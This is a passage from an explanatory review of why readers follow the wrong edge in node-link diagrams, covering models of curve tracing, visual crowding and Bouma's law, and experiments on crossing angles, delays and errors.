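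The experimenters first trained the gates on 50,000 drawings with the correct answers supplied, then held them constant. The second group learned by trial and error to select a blue pixel on the same curve as a red one, and was rewarded for each correct choice. Its training began with 3-pixel curves and progressed to 7-pixel curves. All five networks reached 100 percent accuracy, after an average of 23,200 trials, and traced fifteen new 30-pixel curves without a mistake. They had learned to pass activity from one piece of a curve to the next, which works at any length, rather than just memorizing the training curves.

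The networks reproduced the monkeys' bottleneck result without having been trained on those drawings. A narrow gap delayed the extra activity beyond the bottleneck but not before it. Mollard and colleagues also compared the networks with human response times for Jeurissen and colleagues' scrambled shapes. After some retraining, and with gates suited to filled shapes, the networks explained 55 percent of the variance in response times, compared with 63 percent for the original growth-cone model. Noise in the data limited any model to about 67 percent. Networks with only two or three scales did significantly worse, which supports the idea that people use several scales.

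The networks are weaker evidence about how the brain learns to choose a scale, because grouping did not develop reliably at every scale when Mollard and colleagues trained both groups of units together by reward. We can also learn little about human errors from the perfect scores, because the gates exist to prevent spill-over. The scores show that a network can trace quickly without spilling if its gates are accurate, but a brain with less reliable gates might make the mistakes that the networks avoid.

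### A model in which tracing stops

Schmid and Neumann's model, described in *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* (2025), produces a similar effect of spacing with a different design. It has three visual areas, V1, V2 and V4, with larger receptive fields in the higher areas. A separate map records which places the activity has reached and allows it to spread to places nearby. Schmid and Neumann suggest that this map corresponds to part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the visual cortex, but no experiment has yet tested whether the thalamus does this during tracing.

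In one simulation, the target and distractor were far apart at both ends and close together in the middle. Activity advanced by 2.14 neurons per time step in the first wide section, 1.63 in the narrow section and 2.12 in the second wide section. The speed therefore fell by about a quarter in the narrow section, much less than in the worked example, where the narrow section took four times as long per degree.

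Schmid and Neumann then removed the feedback from V4 to V2. Tracing speed fell to about 1.5 neurons per step in all three sections, so the narrow section was no longer slower than the others. In the intact model, V4 speeds up tracing where the lines are far apart but barely helps where they are close. Tracing therefore slows in the narrow section mostly because it loses that help, as the growth-cone model predicts.

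In the simulations, as in monkeys, the extra activity in V1 arrives later at points farther along the curve, remains there after the front has passed, and spreads more slowly near a distractor. The model also takes longer to trace longer curves, as people do, and traces broken lines at about the same speed as solid ones. It only partly reproduces the effect of curvature on human tracing. A single ring slows the model only when the ring is very small, and the model's speed on nested rings does not depend on their curvature.

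Schmid and Neumann also tested their model on drawings of a dashed target line winding through many similar dashes. The model traced some of these lines completely. When the target bent too sharply or a distractor in line with it was too close, the activity stopped before reaching the end. Tracing could therefore fail without the activity continuing on the distractor. One likely reason is that the model's feedback supports fragments that continue a line but suppresses fragments off to its side, so two close neighbours can weaken each other.

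If human tracing sometimes stops in the same way, a nearby line could cause errors without spill-over. In a diagram, a reader who loses B–C halfway has to guess where it ends or find it again, and may start following F–G instead.

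## Is visual crowding the cause?

A reader can lose track of edge B–C even when both it and F–G are plainly visible. One possible reason is visual crowding, which makes neighbouring objects hard to tell apart in peripheral vision. Readers see most of any long line peripherally. Vision scientists have measured crowding in detail, though mostly with letters. No one seems to have tested whether it makes people follow the wrong edge in a node-link diagram, so its role in these errors is an inference.

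### How crowding differs from blur, masking, overlap and clutter

*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) defines crowding as the failure to recognize an object because of the clutter around it. In the main experiment, people kept their eyes on a cross while three letters appeared for 150 milliseconds to the left, to the right, above or below it. They then picked the middle letter from a list of nine. The crowding distance, or critical spacing, is the centre-to-centre distance between the middle letter and its neighbours at which people reach a set accuracy, here 70 percent. At smaller distances, people make more errors.

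Crowding is different from blur. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) shows two ducks of the same size, equally far from where the viewer is looking. The viewer can see which way the lone duck faces but not the one surrounded by other ducks, even though blur would affect both equally. Sharp eyesight doesn't protect people from crowding either. Among the 50 people Kurzawski and colleagues tested, visual acuity at the centre of gaze had almost no correlation (0.04) with crowding away from it.

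Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004), in *Crowding is unlike ordinary masking*, distinguish crowding, which disturbs how the visual system combines features into an object, from ordinary masking, in which one pattern makes another hard to detect. Herzog, Sayim and colleagues (2015) point out in *Crowding, grouping, and object recognition* that people can easily tell a crowded target is there but can't identify its features. If edges crowded each other, a reader would see lines in the right place without knowing which one they had been following.

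Objects can crowd each other without touching. Overlap, as when an edge runs underneath a node, can hide the answer altogether, but when two edges crowd each other, the answer is still in the drawing, and the reader could find it by looking from a better position.

General clutter can slow a reader down without crowding. A diagram with 500 edges takes a long time to search even if the edge the reader is following has no close neighbour. Crowding depends mostly on what is near the target, so local edge density should matter more than the total number of edges. However, Strasburger cites experiments in which objects beyond the critical spacing still had some effect.

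### Bouma's law

In 1970 Herman Bouma showed people a lowercase letter to the left or right of fixation for 200 milliseconds, alone or between two x's. Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021) replotted his data in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*. At 5 degrees from fixation, people identified about 80 percent of letters shown alone. They did just as well when the x's were 2.4 degrees from the letter, but scored below 60 percent at 1.5 degrees. Bouma concluded that a letter needs empty space around it extending about half its distance from fixation.

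The modern form of Bouma's law is a straight line:

*s* = *b*(*φ* + *φ*₀)

Here *s* is the crowding distance and *φ* the eccentricity, both in degrees. The slope *b* is the Bouma factor, and *φ*₀ is a small constant that keeps the crowding distance above zero at the centre of gaze. Kurzawski and colleagues estimated *b* as 0.23 and *φ*₀ as 0.24 degrees, and with these values the formula accounted for 82 percent of the variance in their measurements. At 5 degrees it gives 0.23 × 5.24, or 1.2 degrees, about half the distance the classic rule gives.

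Some of that disagreement comes from the choice of criterion. Coates and colleagues found that Bouma's data give a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 if critical spacing is defined as the spacing at which accuracy falls to 60 percent of its level without neighbours, and 0.6 to 0.7 if the threshold is 90 percent. Bouma later wrote "0.4 to 0.5". Kurzawski and colleagues took several experiments that used letters or symbols to the right of fixation and corrected for differences in method. The corrected factor was 0.35 for Bouma's data and 0.24 for their own, and the average over five modern studies was 0.30.

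Crowding also depends on the neighbour's direction. A radial neighbour lies on the line through the point of gaze and the target, either nearer to the point of gaze than the target or farther out. A tangential neighbour lies to the side of that line and has to be much closer to the target to cause crowding. The tangential crowding distance was 0.55 times the radial one in the 50-person experiment, and *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* (2025) also treats the radial distance as typically twice the tangential one. When a reader looks at B and follows B–C to the right, F–G lies to the side, so the smaller distance applies.

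### How much of a line escapes crowding?

Suppose two parallel edges are 3 millimetres apart and the reader sits 60 centimetres from the screen. The gap spans 2 arctan(3/1200), or 0.29 degrees. If we ignore the small constant, crowding begins at an eccentricity equal to the gap divided by the Bouma factor.

| Bouma factor | Crowding begins at | Distance on the screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5, the classic value | 0.6 degrees | 6 mm |
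| 0.30, the average of five modern studies | 1.0 degrees | 10 mm |
| 0.15, half of that, for a neighbour to the side | 1.9 degrees | 20 mm |

The last row fits this case best, so the classic rule probably overstates crowding between parallel edges about threefold. B–C and F–G are 5 millimetres apart, which moves the limit to 33 millimetres from where the reader is looking. Because B–C is 80 millimetres long, a reader who keeps looking at B should have trouble isolating the last part of the edge, but two well-placed glances would cover all of it.

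Like tracing time, these distances in millimetres don't depend on how far away the reader sits, except close to the centre of gaze, where the constant matters. The crowding distance there averaged 0.08 degrees, or 0.8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Edges closer together than this might crowd each other even when the reader looks straight at them, in which case moving closer or zooming in helps.

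All of this assumes that crowding affects lines the way it affects letters. Coates and colleagues limited their review to letters and similar symbols partly because simple lines complicate the results. Adding lines around a target can make the neighbours group together and free the target from crowding. But crowding gets worse when the target resembles its neighbours, and the edges in most diagrams look almost identical.

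A dense diagram also differs from a row of three letters. Strasburger discusses an experiment with densely cluttered displays in which the half-eccentricity rule failed and a rule based on the nearest neighbour fitted better. The experiment tested only one eccentricity, so crowding distance in such displays may still grow in proportion to eccentricity, but with a factor much smaller than one half. The figures in the table are best treated as rough guesses for edges.

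### The resolution of attention

Someone tracing a line needs to keep their attention on that line and off the next, but doesn't need to identify anything. Intriligator and Cavanagh (2001), in *The spatial resolution of visual attention*, measured how far apart objects have to be for people to attend to just one of them.

In the first task, people tracked moving items from many viewing distances. Once the whole display spanned less than 1 degree, they could no longer keep track of a particular item, although they could still see the items and their movement. The limit was about the same for one target as for three, so the failures weren't caused by having too many things to track.

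The other task used dense, stationary displays to measure the closest spacing at which people could single out one item, which they must do before they can step to the next. Items had to be about 50 percent farther apart radially than tangentially. Intriligator and Cavanagh estimated that attention can reach at most about 60 separate items in the central 30 degrees of vision.

These results are more relevant to path tracing than letter-recognition results are, because they concern only selecting a location. They also limit the idea that viewing distance hardly matters for tracing. A reader who can see two edges clearly may still be unable to stay on one if the edges are too close together for attention to separate.

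But the items in these experiments were separate objects, whereas an edge is continuous, so the reader can use each part of it to find the next. A reader who couldn't pick out the fourth of ten parallel lines halfway along might still get to that point by following the line from its starting node.

### Can a contour be crowded?

Several experiments have studied crowding using contours made of small striped patches, like those in the pathfinder experiments. In *Ladder contours are undetectable in the periphery*, May and Hess (2007) hid a smooth path of patches among distractors. In "snakes" the stripes ran along the path, and in "ladders" they ran across it like rungs. When the paths were straight, people easily detected both kinds at the centre of gaze, but 6 degrees away they could detect only the snakes. The difference remained when May and Hess tilted the patches at random to make the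 task harder at the centre.

One proposal is that crowding hides the ladders. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025) explain the idea in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*. The visual system groups patches that fall within the same region. This region is larger away from the centre of gaze, so it may contain patches from both the path and the background. Patches that line up end to end group together more strongly than rungs do, so a rung may join a background patch that happens to line up with it and form a false snake.

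This resembles a wrong-edge error, since a piece of one path gets attached to something outside it. But a diagram's edges are like snakes, not ladders, and straight snakes were still detectable at 6 degrees.

In *The same binding in contour integration and crowding*, Chakravarthi and Pelli (2011) tested whether the process that helps people see contours also causes crowding. They showed people a letter made of striped patches, placed away from the centre of gaze. In one task, people identified the letter, which required combining the patches. In the other, they reported the phase of a single patch (the position of its light and dark stripes), which required keeping it separate from its neighbours. Both tasks used the same display, and the experimenters varied how well the patches lined up.

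Better alignment made the letter easier to identify and the single patch harder to judge. People were equally sensitive to alignment in both tasks, which is good evidence that the same binding occurs in both. If so, crowding between edges should depend on how well pieces of the two edges line up. Parts of B–C line up with each other, while F–G is off to the side, so the correct pieces should bind more strongly. Just beyond a shallow crossing, both continuations are nearly in line with the edge the reader has been following, so the wrong one might bind almost as well. By this reasoning, crowding is more likely to cause errors at shallow crossings than between parallel edges, though the experiment tested neither.

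However, parallel neighbours may also interfere with contour detection. *Reduced Crowding and Poor Contour Detection in Schizophrenia* cites an earlier finding by Robol and colleagues that contours are harder to detect when the surrounding patches are nearly parallel to them. The later paper attributes part of this effect to crowding, because many of the contours appeared away from the centre of gaze.

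Reuther and colleagues measured how much contrast 12 people needed to tell whether a snake of seven patches was on the left or the right. They tested three eccentricities and varied the spacing between patches and how much the snake wiggled. At 7 degrees eccentricity, people needed only about 17 to 18 percent contrast, almost regardless of spacing, even when the patches were 3.5 degrees apart. At 10.5 and 15.75 degrees, they needed much more contrast as the spacing grew. At 15.75 degrees, many could not do the task once the patches were 2.36 degrees apart or more.

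These results suggest that the visual system is good at linking the parts of a smooth contour well outside the centre of gaze. A solid edge should be easier still because it has no gaps. But people in this experiment only had to find one contour in a random background. They did not have to tell it from a second contour or say where it ended, as a diagram reader must.

*A Neurophysiologically Plausible Population Code Model for Feature Integration Explains Visual Crowding* describes a computer simulation that shows the same contrast. The model pools signals from neighbouring places. Pooling signals from unrelated objects produced crowding, but pooling made the pieces of contours in a noisy background stand out more clearly. Away from fixation, the model often returned more than one orientation for the same place. With two edges at slightly different angles, this ambiguity could make it unclear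 which direction to follow.

*Masking, crowding, and grouping* points out that most visual processes change with eccentricity, so the fact that crowding and contour grouping both do is, alone, poor evidence that they share a cause. Chakravarthi and Pelli's experiment is stronger evidence of a shared cause because changing the alignment had opposite effects in the two tasks.

### How crowding could put a reader on the wrong edge

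When a reader looks at one point on an edge, the next stretch of it is off-centre in their vision, where a single receptive field is more likely to cover a neighbouring edge as well. Spill-over and the feature mixing that Roelfsema and Houtkamp propose as the cause of crowding both require edges to share a receptive field in this way. Crowding and spill-over may therefore be two descriptions of the same failure.

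Eye movements can also cause errors. To continue along B–C, the reader has to choose a point farther along it and look there. If B–C and F–G crowd each other at that point, the reader may look at F–G instead. Looking straight at F–G removes the crowding, but the reader can't tell from its appearance that they started on a different edge.

Jolicoeur and Ingleton's curve-tracing data give this account some indirect support. The people who saw the curves only briefly had little time to move their eyes, so crowding could explain their extra errors just as well as a fading image does.

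In the same data, halving the size of the pattern had little effect on accuracy. This is consistent with crowding, though it had seemed to count against the idea that narrow gaps cause errors. In a pattern half the size, the curves are half as far apart but also half as far from the centre of gaze, so Bouma's law predicts nearly the same amount of crowding. The small constant in the law predicts slightly more errors with the small patterns. This fits the slight difference in the group with the brief view, though the tighter bends could also explain it.

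### Why it might rarely happen

Most crowding experiments forbid people to look directly at the target, which would make it easier to identify. People do it anyway. Kurzawski and colleagues measured crowding both with an eye tracker, which ensured that people looked at the fixation cross, and without one. At 5 degrees to the left and right of the cross, the average Bouma factor was 0.20 with the eye tracker and 0.12 without it. The researchers attribute the difference to people who peeked toward the places where the letters might appear.

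Readers can look at a diagram as often and for as long as they like. At the centre of gaze, gaps of more than about a millimetre should be wide enough to avoid crowding at a normal viewing distance. Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* that tracing a path may require a viewer to move attention carefully along the edge. In *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, Huang (2008) recorded extra eye movements and delays when diagrams had small crossing angles. If readers notice that a stretch is hard and look at it more closely, crowding will slow them down but leave their answers mostly correct.

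This defence depends on the reader noticing the difficulty. A reader who is unsure which line they are on will probably look again, but one whose eyes have landed on a neighbouring edge may feel quite sure. Nobody has measured how common this is.

Grouping is the other reason to doubt that crowding is the cause. Edges are long, smooth and unbroken, and the contour experiments show that such lines remain detectable well away from the centre of gaze. Crowding also tends to be weak when the neighbours group separately from the target. F–G is a complete line, so the visual system may treat it as a separate object.

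Grouping may not always reduce crowding. Sayim and Cavanagh (2013), in *Grouping and Crowding Affect Target Appearance over Different Spatial Scales*, surrounded a letter T with a close set of Ts and a second set that was sometimes too far away to cause crowding by itself. In the first experiment, crowding fell when the second set had the same orientation as the target, whatever its distance. Two further experiments showed that this grouping had biased people's reports without making them more sensitive to the target. Some apparent relief from crowding may therefore be a change in how people answer. Even good grouping could also join the wrong pieces when two edges run almost in line with each other.

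Crowding is a plausible cause of errors for readers who take in long stretches of a dense diagram at a glance, but a weak one for readers who follow the whole edge with their eyes. Bouma's law can indicate where crowding might cause errors, but not how many readers will end up at the wrong node.

### An experiment that could settle it

Diagram researchers have paid little attention to whether crowding causes path-tracing errors. Bae and colleagues describe networks as understudied in research on graphical perception. Their framework connects five perceptual mechanisms to the tasks people do with networks, and crowding isn't one of them. No experiment with node-link diagrams appears to have varied both edge spacing and eccentricity.

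Such an experiment could use a drawing in which a target edge and a distractor edge start at different nodes, run side by side for a short stretch, then diverge to nodes far apart. Two other edges, well away from the pair, would lead to two other end nodes. Participants would name the node at the end of the target edge. If they were only guessing, their wrong answers should be spread over the other three end nodes, but if they had switched edges, most wrong answers should be the node at the end of the distractor.

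The experimenters would vary the gap between the edges and the distance of the tight stretch from the point of gaze. They should change that distance by moving the fixation cross, not the drawing, so that the length of edge to trace stays the same. The drawing would disappear whenever an eye tracker detected that the participant had looked away from the cross. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from the screen, with a factor of 0.15, errors should begin at a gap of about 1.6 millimetres when the tight stretch is 1 degree from the cross, and at about 12.6 millimetres when it is 8 degrees from the cross.

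Participants should also say, in separate trials, how many lines they see in the tight stretch. If they correctly see two but still name the wrong end node, blur can't be the explanation. Another set of trials could place the cross so that the distractor in the tight stretch lies beyond the target rather than beside it. If crowding is the cause, people should then need a gap about twice as wide. Blur alone gives no obvious reason to expect such a large difference.

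Finally, some participants should be free to move their eyes while the eye tracker records where they look. If wrong-edge errors almost disappear in this group, crowding can cause them but readers normally avoid it. If the errors remain and occur mainly when people never look directly at the tight stretch, crowding is a practical problem for diagrams. If the errors depend on the gap between the edges but not on where people look, the cause is something else.

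## Do lines that cross at small angles cause errors or only delay?

In the nine-node drawing, a reader coming from A sees two lines leave the 7-degree crossing in almost the same direction, and one of them leads to the wrong node. Experiments clearly show that crossings like this slow people down, but there is much less evidence that they cause people to end up at the wrong node.

### Why a small angle should be confusing

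In *Cognitive Measurements of Graph Aesthetics*, Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002) explained why the crossing angle should matter. Visual neurons that prefer lines at one angle are only coarsely tuned, so one that prefers horizontal lines also responds to lines tilted by up to roughly 30 degrees. Two lines therefore activate many of the same neurons when they cross at a small angle, but different neurons when they cross at a right angle. According to Huang, Eades and Hong's account of this argument in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*, acute crossings could be more confusing than nearly right-angled ones when people must process a drawing rapidly.

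A simplified calculation shows how the overlap depends on the angle. Suppose that a neuron responds fully to any line within 30 degrees of its preferred angle and not at all to other lines, and that the preferred angles are evenly spread. If two lines cross at an angle *θ* of up to 60 degrees, the share of neurons that respond to both is:

1 − *θ*/60

At 7 degrees the lines share 88 percent of their neurons, at 30 degrees they share half, and at 60 degrees or more they share none. Real neurons respond less and less as a line tilts away from their preferred angle, so the true overlap has no sharp cutoff. Even so, if overlap causes the confusion, very shallow crossings should be the worst, and widening an already large angle should help little.

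A reader may still be able to follow the right line when both lines activate the same neurons. Each neuron responds only within its receptive field, so the overlap matters mainly near the crossing, before the two lines have moved apart. In monkeys, V1 still distinguished the target curve from the distractor after they had crossed. Even if the overlap does confuse a reader, the result may be only a delay if the reader notices and stops to check, or an error if the reader doesn't notice and carries on along the wrong line.

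### What people's eyes did at the crossings

Huang first looked for an effect of crossings in five pairs of drawings with 9 to 11 nodes. In each pair, the shortest path had several crossings in one drawing and none in the other. Twelve people took an average of 9.36 seconds with the crossings and 7.78 seconds without them. But the eye-tracking videos showed their eyes moving smoothly through the crossings, and they took slightly less time on one drawing with eight crossings on the path than on its counterpart with none. They seemed to lose time on edges that headed toward the target but did not lead there.

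The networks in this experiment were tiny, and most of the crossings were close to 90 degrees, so Huang used a larger network and smaller angles in the 2008 eye-tracking study. Sixteen people looked for the shortest path between two nodes in a network of 32 nodes and 43 edges. The network had two separate parts, one of which contained the six-edge path. Huang drew the network in three ways, keeping the path the same and rearranging the other part so that its edges missed the path, crossed it at nearly 90 degrees or crossed it at small angles.

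The participants did the task once with the two end nodes highlighted and once without highlighting, when they had to find the nodes first.

| | No crossings on the path | Crossings near 90 degrees | Crossings at small angles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median time, end nodes highlighted | 6.81 s | 14.74 s | 29.41 s |
| Median time, end nodes not highlighted | 9.54 s | 16.28 s | 33.58 s |
| Wrong answers in either version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

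Nobody gave a wrong answer, but all the differences in time between the drawings were statistically significant. When the end nodes were highlighted, crossings near 90 degrees about doubled the time, and small-angle crossings doubled it again.

The drawing with small angles also had more crossings, so Huang did not attribute the whole delay to the angles. The videos link the delay to small angles more directly. With crossings near 90 degrees, people's eyes moved more slowly than without crossings, but still smoothly. With small angles, their eyes moved very slowly and went back and forth around the crossing points, especially along one edge of the path. One participant explained that at a small angle you have to be careful to "make sure you end up at the right node".

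The delay is too long to come only from slower tracing within a glance. The small-angle drawing took almost 15 seconds longer than the one with crossings near 90 degrees. The participants sat about 40 centimetres from a 14-inch laptop screen, which is roughly 39 degrees wide at that distance. At 40 degrees per second, the average rate in the 1986 curve-tracing experiments, a person could trace a line across the whole screen in about a second. People probably spent most of the extra time looking again at parts of the path they had already followed, as their back-and-forth eye movements suggest.

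### Why nobody gave a wrong answer

The perfect scores did not surprise Huang, because only one path joined the two end nodes. Participants therefore could not make the most common kind of search error, which is choosing a longer route.

The design may also have hidden wrong-edge errors. The edges that crossed the path belonged to the other part of the network, which had no connection to the target. Someone who switched to one of them would have had to go back, unless a second slip returned them to the path. The switch would then have added to the response time without producing a wrong answer. This is an inference from the design, because Huang described the eye movements but did not count how often people followed a wrong edge.

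The nine-node drawing works the same way. Suppose a reader is looking for a path from A to D and switches to E–F at the crossing. They arrive at F, from which they can reach only E, G and H. To reach D, they would need to make another mistake, such as thinking that the edge from C to D ends at H. But if the reader is asked which node the edge from A leads to and makes the same switch, they will answer "F" and have no reason to check. In a network where most nodes are connected, a switch can also lead to the target by another route, and the reader may report a path that doesn't exist.

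Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate error rate. If the small-angle drawing caused wrong answers 17 percent of the time, all sixteen people would still answer correctly in about one in twenty experiments. The participants did the task twice, but two answers from the same person are weaker evidence than answers from two people.

Huang also asked participants to answer as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and the drawing stayed on the screen until they responded. They could therefore recheck a crossing, which would make them slower but more accurate. Under time pressure, the same crossing might cause mistakes instead of delay, much as people in the curve-tracing experiments made more errors when they saw the curves only briefly. Ware and colleagues' prediction was about rapid processing, so a task without a time limit is a weak test of it.

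### The same people did make search errors

The sixteen participants were not so careful that they never made mistakes. Huang also had them look for shortest paths in three drawings of another network, designed to test whether people prefer edges that head toward the target. In one drawing, fifteen of them first searched a longer path that was closer to the straight line to the target, and three of the sixteen (18.75 percent) gave a wrong answer.

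In the other two drawings, the shortest path ran close to the straight line and had three crossings near 90 degrees. With the end nodes highlighted, five people (31.25 percent) gave a wrong answer for the first drawing and nobody did for the second. Without highlighting, six people (37.5 percent) were wrong on the first and two (12.5 percent) on the second. The first drawing had 12 crossings in total and the second had 37, so the total number of crossings does not explain why the first produced more errors.

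With the more difficult drawing, people spent most of their time searching a part with more crossings, and most of those who found the correct path found it late. Some participants said that a path of a few long edges was harder to see than one with many short steps. The mistakes therefore seem to be search errors, although a few people may also have switched to a wrong edge by accident.

Unlike the drawings that tested crossing angles, these drawings offered other routes to the target, which could explain why people made errors only with these. The difference in error rates is therefore not evidence that crossings are harmless, because a reader who followed the wrong line at a crossing in the crossing-angle drawings was unlikely to give a wrong answer as a result.

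The small-angle drawing did lead to errors in another task, finding the node with the most edges. Huang attributed these errors to the narrow angles between edges meeting at a node, not to the crossings.

### Seven conditions in a controlled experiment

Huang, Hong and Eades (2008) tested the angle more systematically in *Effects of Crossing Angles*. According to Huang and Huang, participants counted the edges of a path in each of sixteen graphs. Each graph had seven versions, one without crossings and six in which separate edges crossed the path at a particular angle of up to 90 degrees. The path had the same shape in all seven versions. Participants took longer when the angles were smaller.

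The first study in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*, with 22 people, appears to be a fuller report of the same experiment. Huang, Eades and Hong say they had already reported it briefly at a conference, and the task is the same. The two papers therefore probably provide one controlled result, not two.

Huang (2015), in a set of tutorial slides titled *Developing aesthetics for graph drawing based on eye tracking*, reports that the relationship between angle and time had both a linear and a quadratic component, so each additional degree did not save the same amount of time. Angles of 70 degrees or more were equivalent to no crossings. Together these results suggest that response time falls as the angle widens and levels off by about 70 degrees. The overlap calculation predicts a similar pattern, but some of the delay may be due to spacing, because the lines were also closer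 together at smaller angles.

Huang, Eades and Hong used equivalence testing to check whether two conditions were practically the same. This method first sets the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. When an ordinary test finds no evidence of a difference, the two conditions may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart. The result for 70 degrees is therefore stronger than a failure to find a delay.

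A 70-degree crossing is no better than a 90-degree one, but some software scores it as better. *PREVis* (2024), which presents a questionnaire about how readable people find a visualization, also scored its test drawings with Greadability.js, a program that takes 70 degrees as the ideal crossing angle and gives lower scores for angles further from 70 in either direction. All the other scores matched the expected order of readability, but the crossing-angle score did not. One drawing had a single crossing at about 90 degrees, which lowered its score even though a right-angle crossing should hardly trouble a reader.

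The controlled experiment is good evidence that small crossing angles cause delay, but weaker evidence about errors. Huang's slides report only its effects on time, whereas they report effects on both response time and errors for another experiment, on dead-end branches that pointed toward or away from the target. This contrast suggests that the crossing angle had no clear effect on errors, but the evidence is weak because slides often omit results.

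Readers may also have made slips in the counting task that didn't show in their answers, as they may have with the 2008 drawings. Separate edges crossed the path, so a reader who switched to one would probably have reached its end without finding the target node. They could then have gone back and still given the right number.

### One shallow crossing may be enough

In the second study of *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*, 37 people looked for the shortest path between two nodes in drawings of real-world networks. The lines crossed at many different angles, so Huang, Eades and Hong compared four ways of summarizing them. The smallest crossing angle on the path predicted performance best.

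A path can have a high average crossing angle even if one of its crossings is at a very small angle. For example, a path with crossings at 80, 80, 80 and 8 degrees averages 62 degrees, while a path with four crossings at 60 degrees averages 60. The first path should be slightly easier to trace if difficulty depends on the average angle, but much harder if it depends on the smallest. The study supports the second prediction, which makes sense if readers pass easily through most crossings and get stuck at the worst one.

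A reader who gets stuck may take longer or switch to the wrong edge, so this result is compatible with both delay and error. Huang, Eades and Hong summarize their findings as better "task performance" with larger angles, which can mean speed, accuracy or both.

Huang and Huang report accuracy separately. People answered more accurately when a drawing's average crossing angle was larger, but the correlation was weak (0.31), and the effect shrank after they accounted for the number of crossings. Their participants also searched for shortest paths, so it is unclear how many of the errors began at a crossing. This is still the most direct evidence that small angles make errors more common in flat drawings.

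### The opposite result in three dimensions

No later experiment with flat drawings seems to have repeated the test and reported wrong-edge errors separately. In the closest recent study, *Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation*, Zhang, Gröne and colleagues (2025) showed 28 people networks of 80 nodes through a virtual reality headset, which gave each eye its own image so that the drawings appeared to have depth. Edges rarely meet in three-dimensional space, but two edges at different depths can look as if they cross. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of these apparent crossings lay on the relevant edges, how far apart the two edges were in depth, and the angle at which they appeared to cross.

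Zhang and colleagues compared drawings whose crossing angles averaged below 30 degrees with drawings whose angles averaged above 60. In the shortest-path task, people gave the correct length on 63.4 percent of trials with small angles (71 of 112) and 47.3 percent of trials with large angles (53 of 112). They also took about 24 percent less time with small angles. The researchers had expected people to do better with large angles, and were surprised enough to check that they had not swapped the two groups of drawings.

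Besides finding shortest paths, participants counted the neighbours two nodes shared and compared a set of edges with a path they had memorized. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all three tasks.

| Apparent crossings | Distance in depth | Small angles | Large angles |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Few | Large | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Few | Small | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Many | Large | 65.5% | 50.0% |
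| Many | Small | 53.6% | 42.9% |

The angle changed accuracy by only about 2 percentage points when there were few crossings, but when there were many, accuracy was 11 to 16 points higher with small angles. When Zhang and colleagues analysed each task separately, the angle had a significant effect on accuracy only in the shortest-path task.

Depth could explain why small angles did no harm. If the reader sees one edge in front of the other, the two are easy to tell apart even when they point in almost the same direction. But this doesn't explain why large angles were worse, or why the same pattern appeared when the edges were close together in depth.

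The way Zhang and colleagues chose the drawings may be part of the reason. They generated more than 10,000 drawings and searched for ones that fitted each condition, rather than adjusting the angles in one drawing. Drawings with many crossings and small angles were rare in two of the three tasks, so the ones they found may have been unusual in other ways. They did not control the lengths of the crossing edges, their directions in space or which of the two was in front. They also classified the drawings by average angle, although the smallest angle on the path had been the better predictor in flat drawings. A path with an average above 60 degrees can still contain one very shallow crossing.

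The statistical evidence for the reversal is also modest. Across all three tasks, small angles' advantage in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). For the shortest-path task alone, the p-value was 0.028, but this was one of several comparisons, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. By contrast, having fewer crossings significantly improved accuracy in all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues call for a larger study of angles to find out whether the result comes from a general mechanism or from their particular setup.

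The study is one of the few experiments to report accuracy by crossing angle, and its results do not support the idea that small angles always cause more errors. It does not overturn the finding that shallow crossings slow people down in flat drawings, because its drawings, display and measure of angle were all different.

### When "slower" becomes "worse"

Later papers often describe these findings more broadly than the data justify. *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings* (2025) cites Huang's eye-tracking work as showing that small angles lead to "poorer performance in path search tasks". Readers could easily conclude that people made mistakes. In the 2008 study, small angles slowed people down, but everyone found the correct path at every angle.

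When choosing a layout, a designer might accept a few shallow crossings in a drawing that people will study carefully, if the crossings only cause delay. But if they also cause people to follow the wrong edge, the drawing could mislead someone who feels sure of the answer. The experiments with flat drawings establish that shallow crossings cause delay. It is plausible that they also raise the error rate, but this is not established, because the main evidence is a weak correlation from a task that mixes slips with search errors.

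Experimenters could detect these slips by asking people to name the node at the end of an edge, as in the proposed crowding experiment. In this version, the two edges would cross instead of running side by side, and the experimenters would vary the crossing angle and limit the viewing time for some participants. They could then see whether a crossing that normally causes a pause leads to a wrong answer when people have no time to look again.

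## Which does the harm: the angle, the spacing or the number of lines?

The edges A–B and E–F in the nine-node drawing cross at about 7 degrees and are never more than 5 millimetres apart. If a reader hesitates there or switches edges, the cause could be the angle or the small gap. Drawings with many shallow crossings also tend to have many lines, which is a third possible cause. A designer could address the angle by turning edges, the gap by spreading them out, or the number of lines by removing some. Experiments have linked all three to slower reading, and the number of crossings to errors as well, but no experiment seems to have varied angle, spacing and number of lines independently.

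### Why shallow crossings bring lines close together

In the 2008 experiment in which people counted the edges of a path, smaller angles also brought the crossing edges closer together. Huang and Huang point out that this closeness might explain some of the extra time.

The link between angle and gap is a matter of geometry. Suppose two straight lines cross at an angle *θ*, and take a point on one of them at a distance *s* from the crossing. A perpendicular from that point to the other line completes a right-angled triangle whose longest side is *s*, so the point lies *s* sin *θ* from the other line. It stays within a gap *g* as long as *s* is no more than *g*/sin *θ*. The same is true on the other side of the crossing, so the lines stay within *g* of each other over a total length of:

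2*g*/sin *θ*

Two edges that cross stay within a distance *g* of each other for a length of 2*g* if they cross at 90 degrees, 4*g* at 30 degrees and about 11.5*g* at 10 degrees. A–B and E–F are within 5 millimetres of each other for 81 millimetres, which is the whole length of A–B. If they crossed at a right angle, they would be that close for only 10 millimetres.

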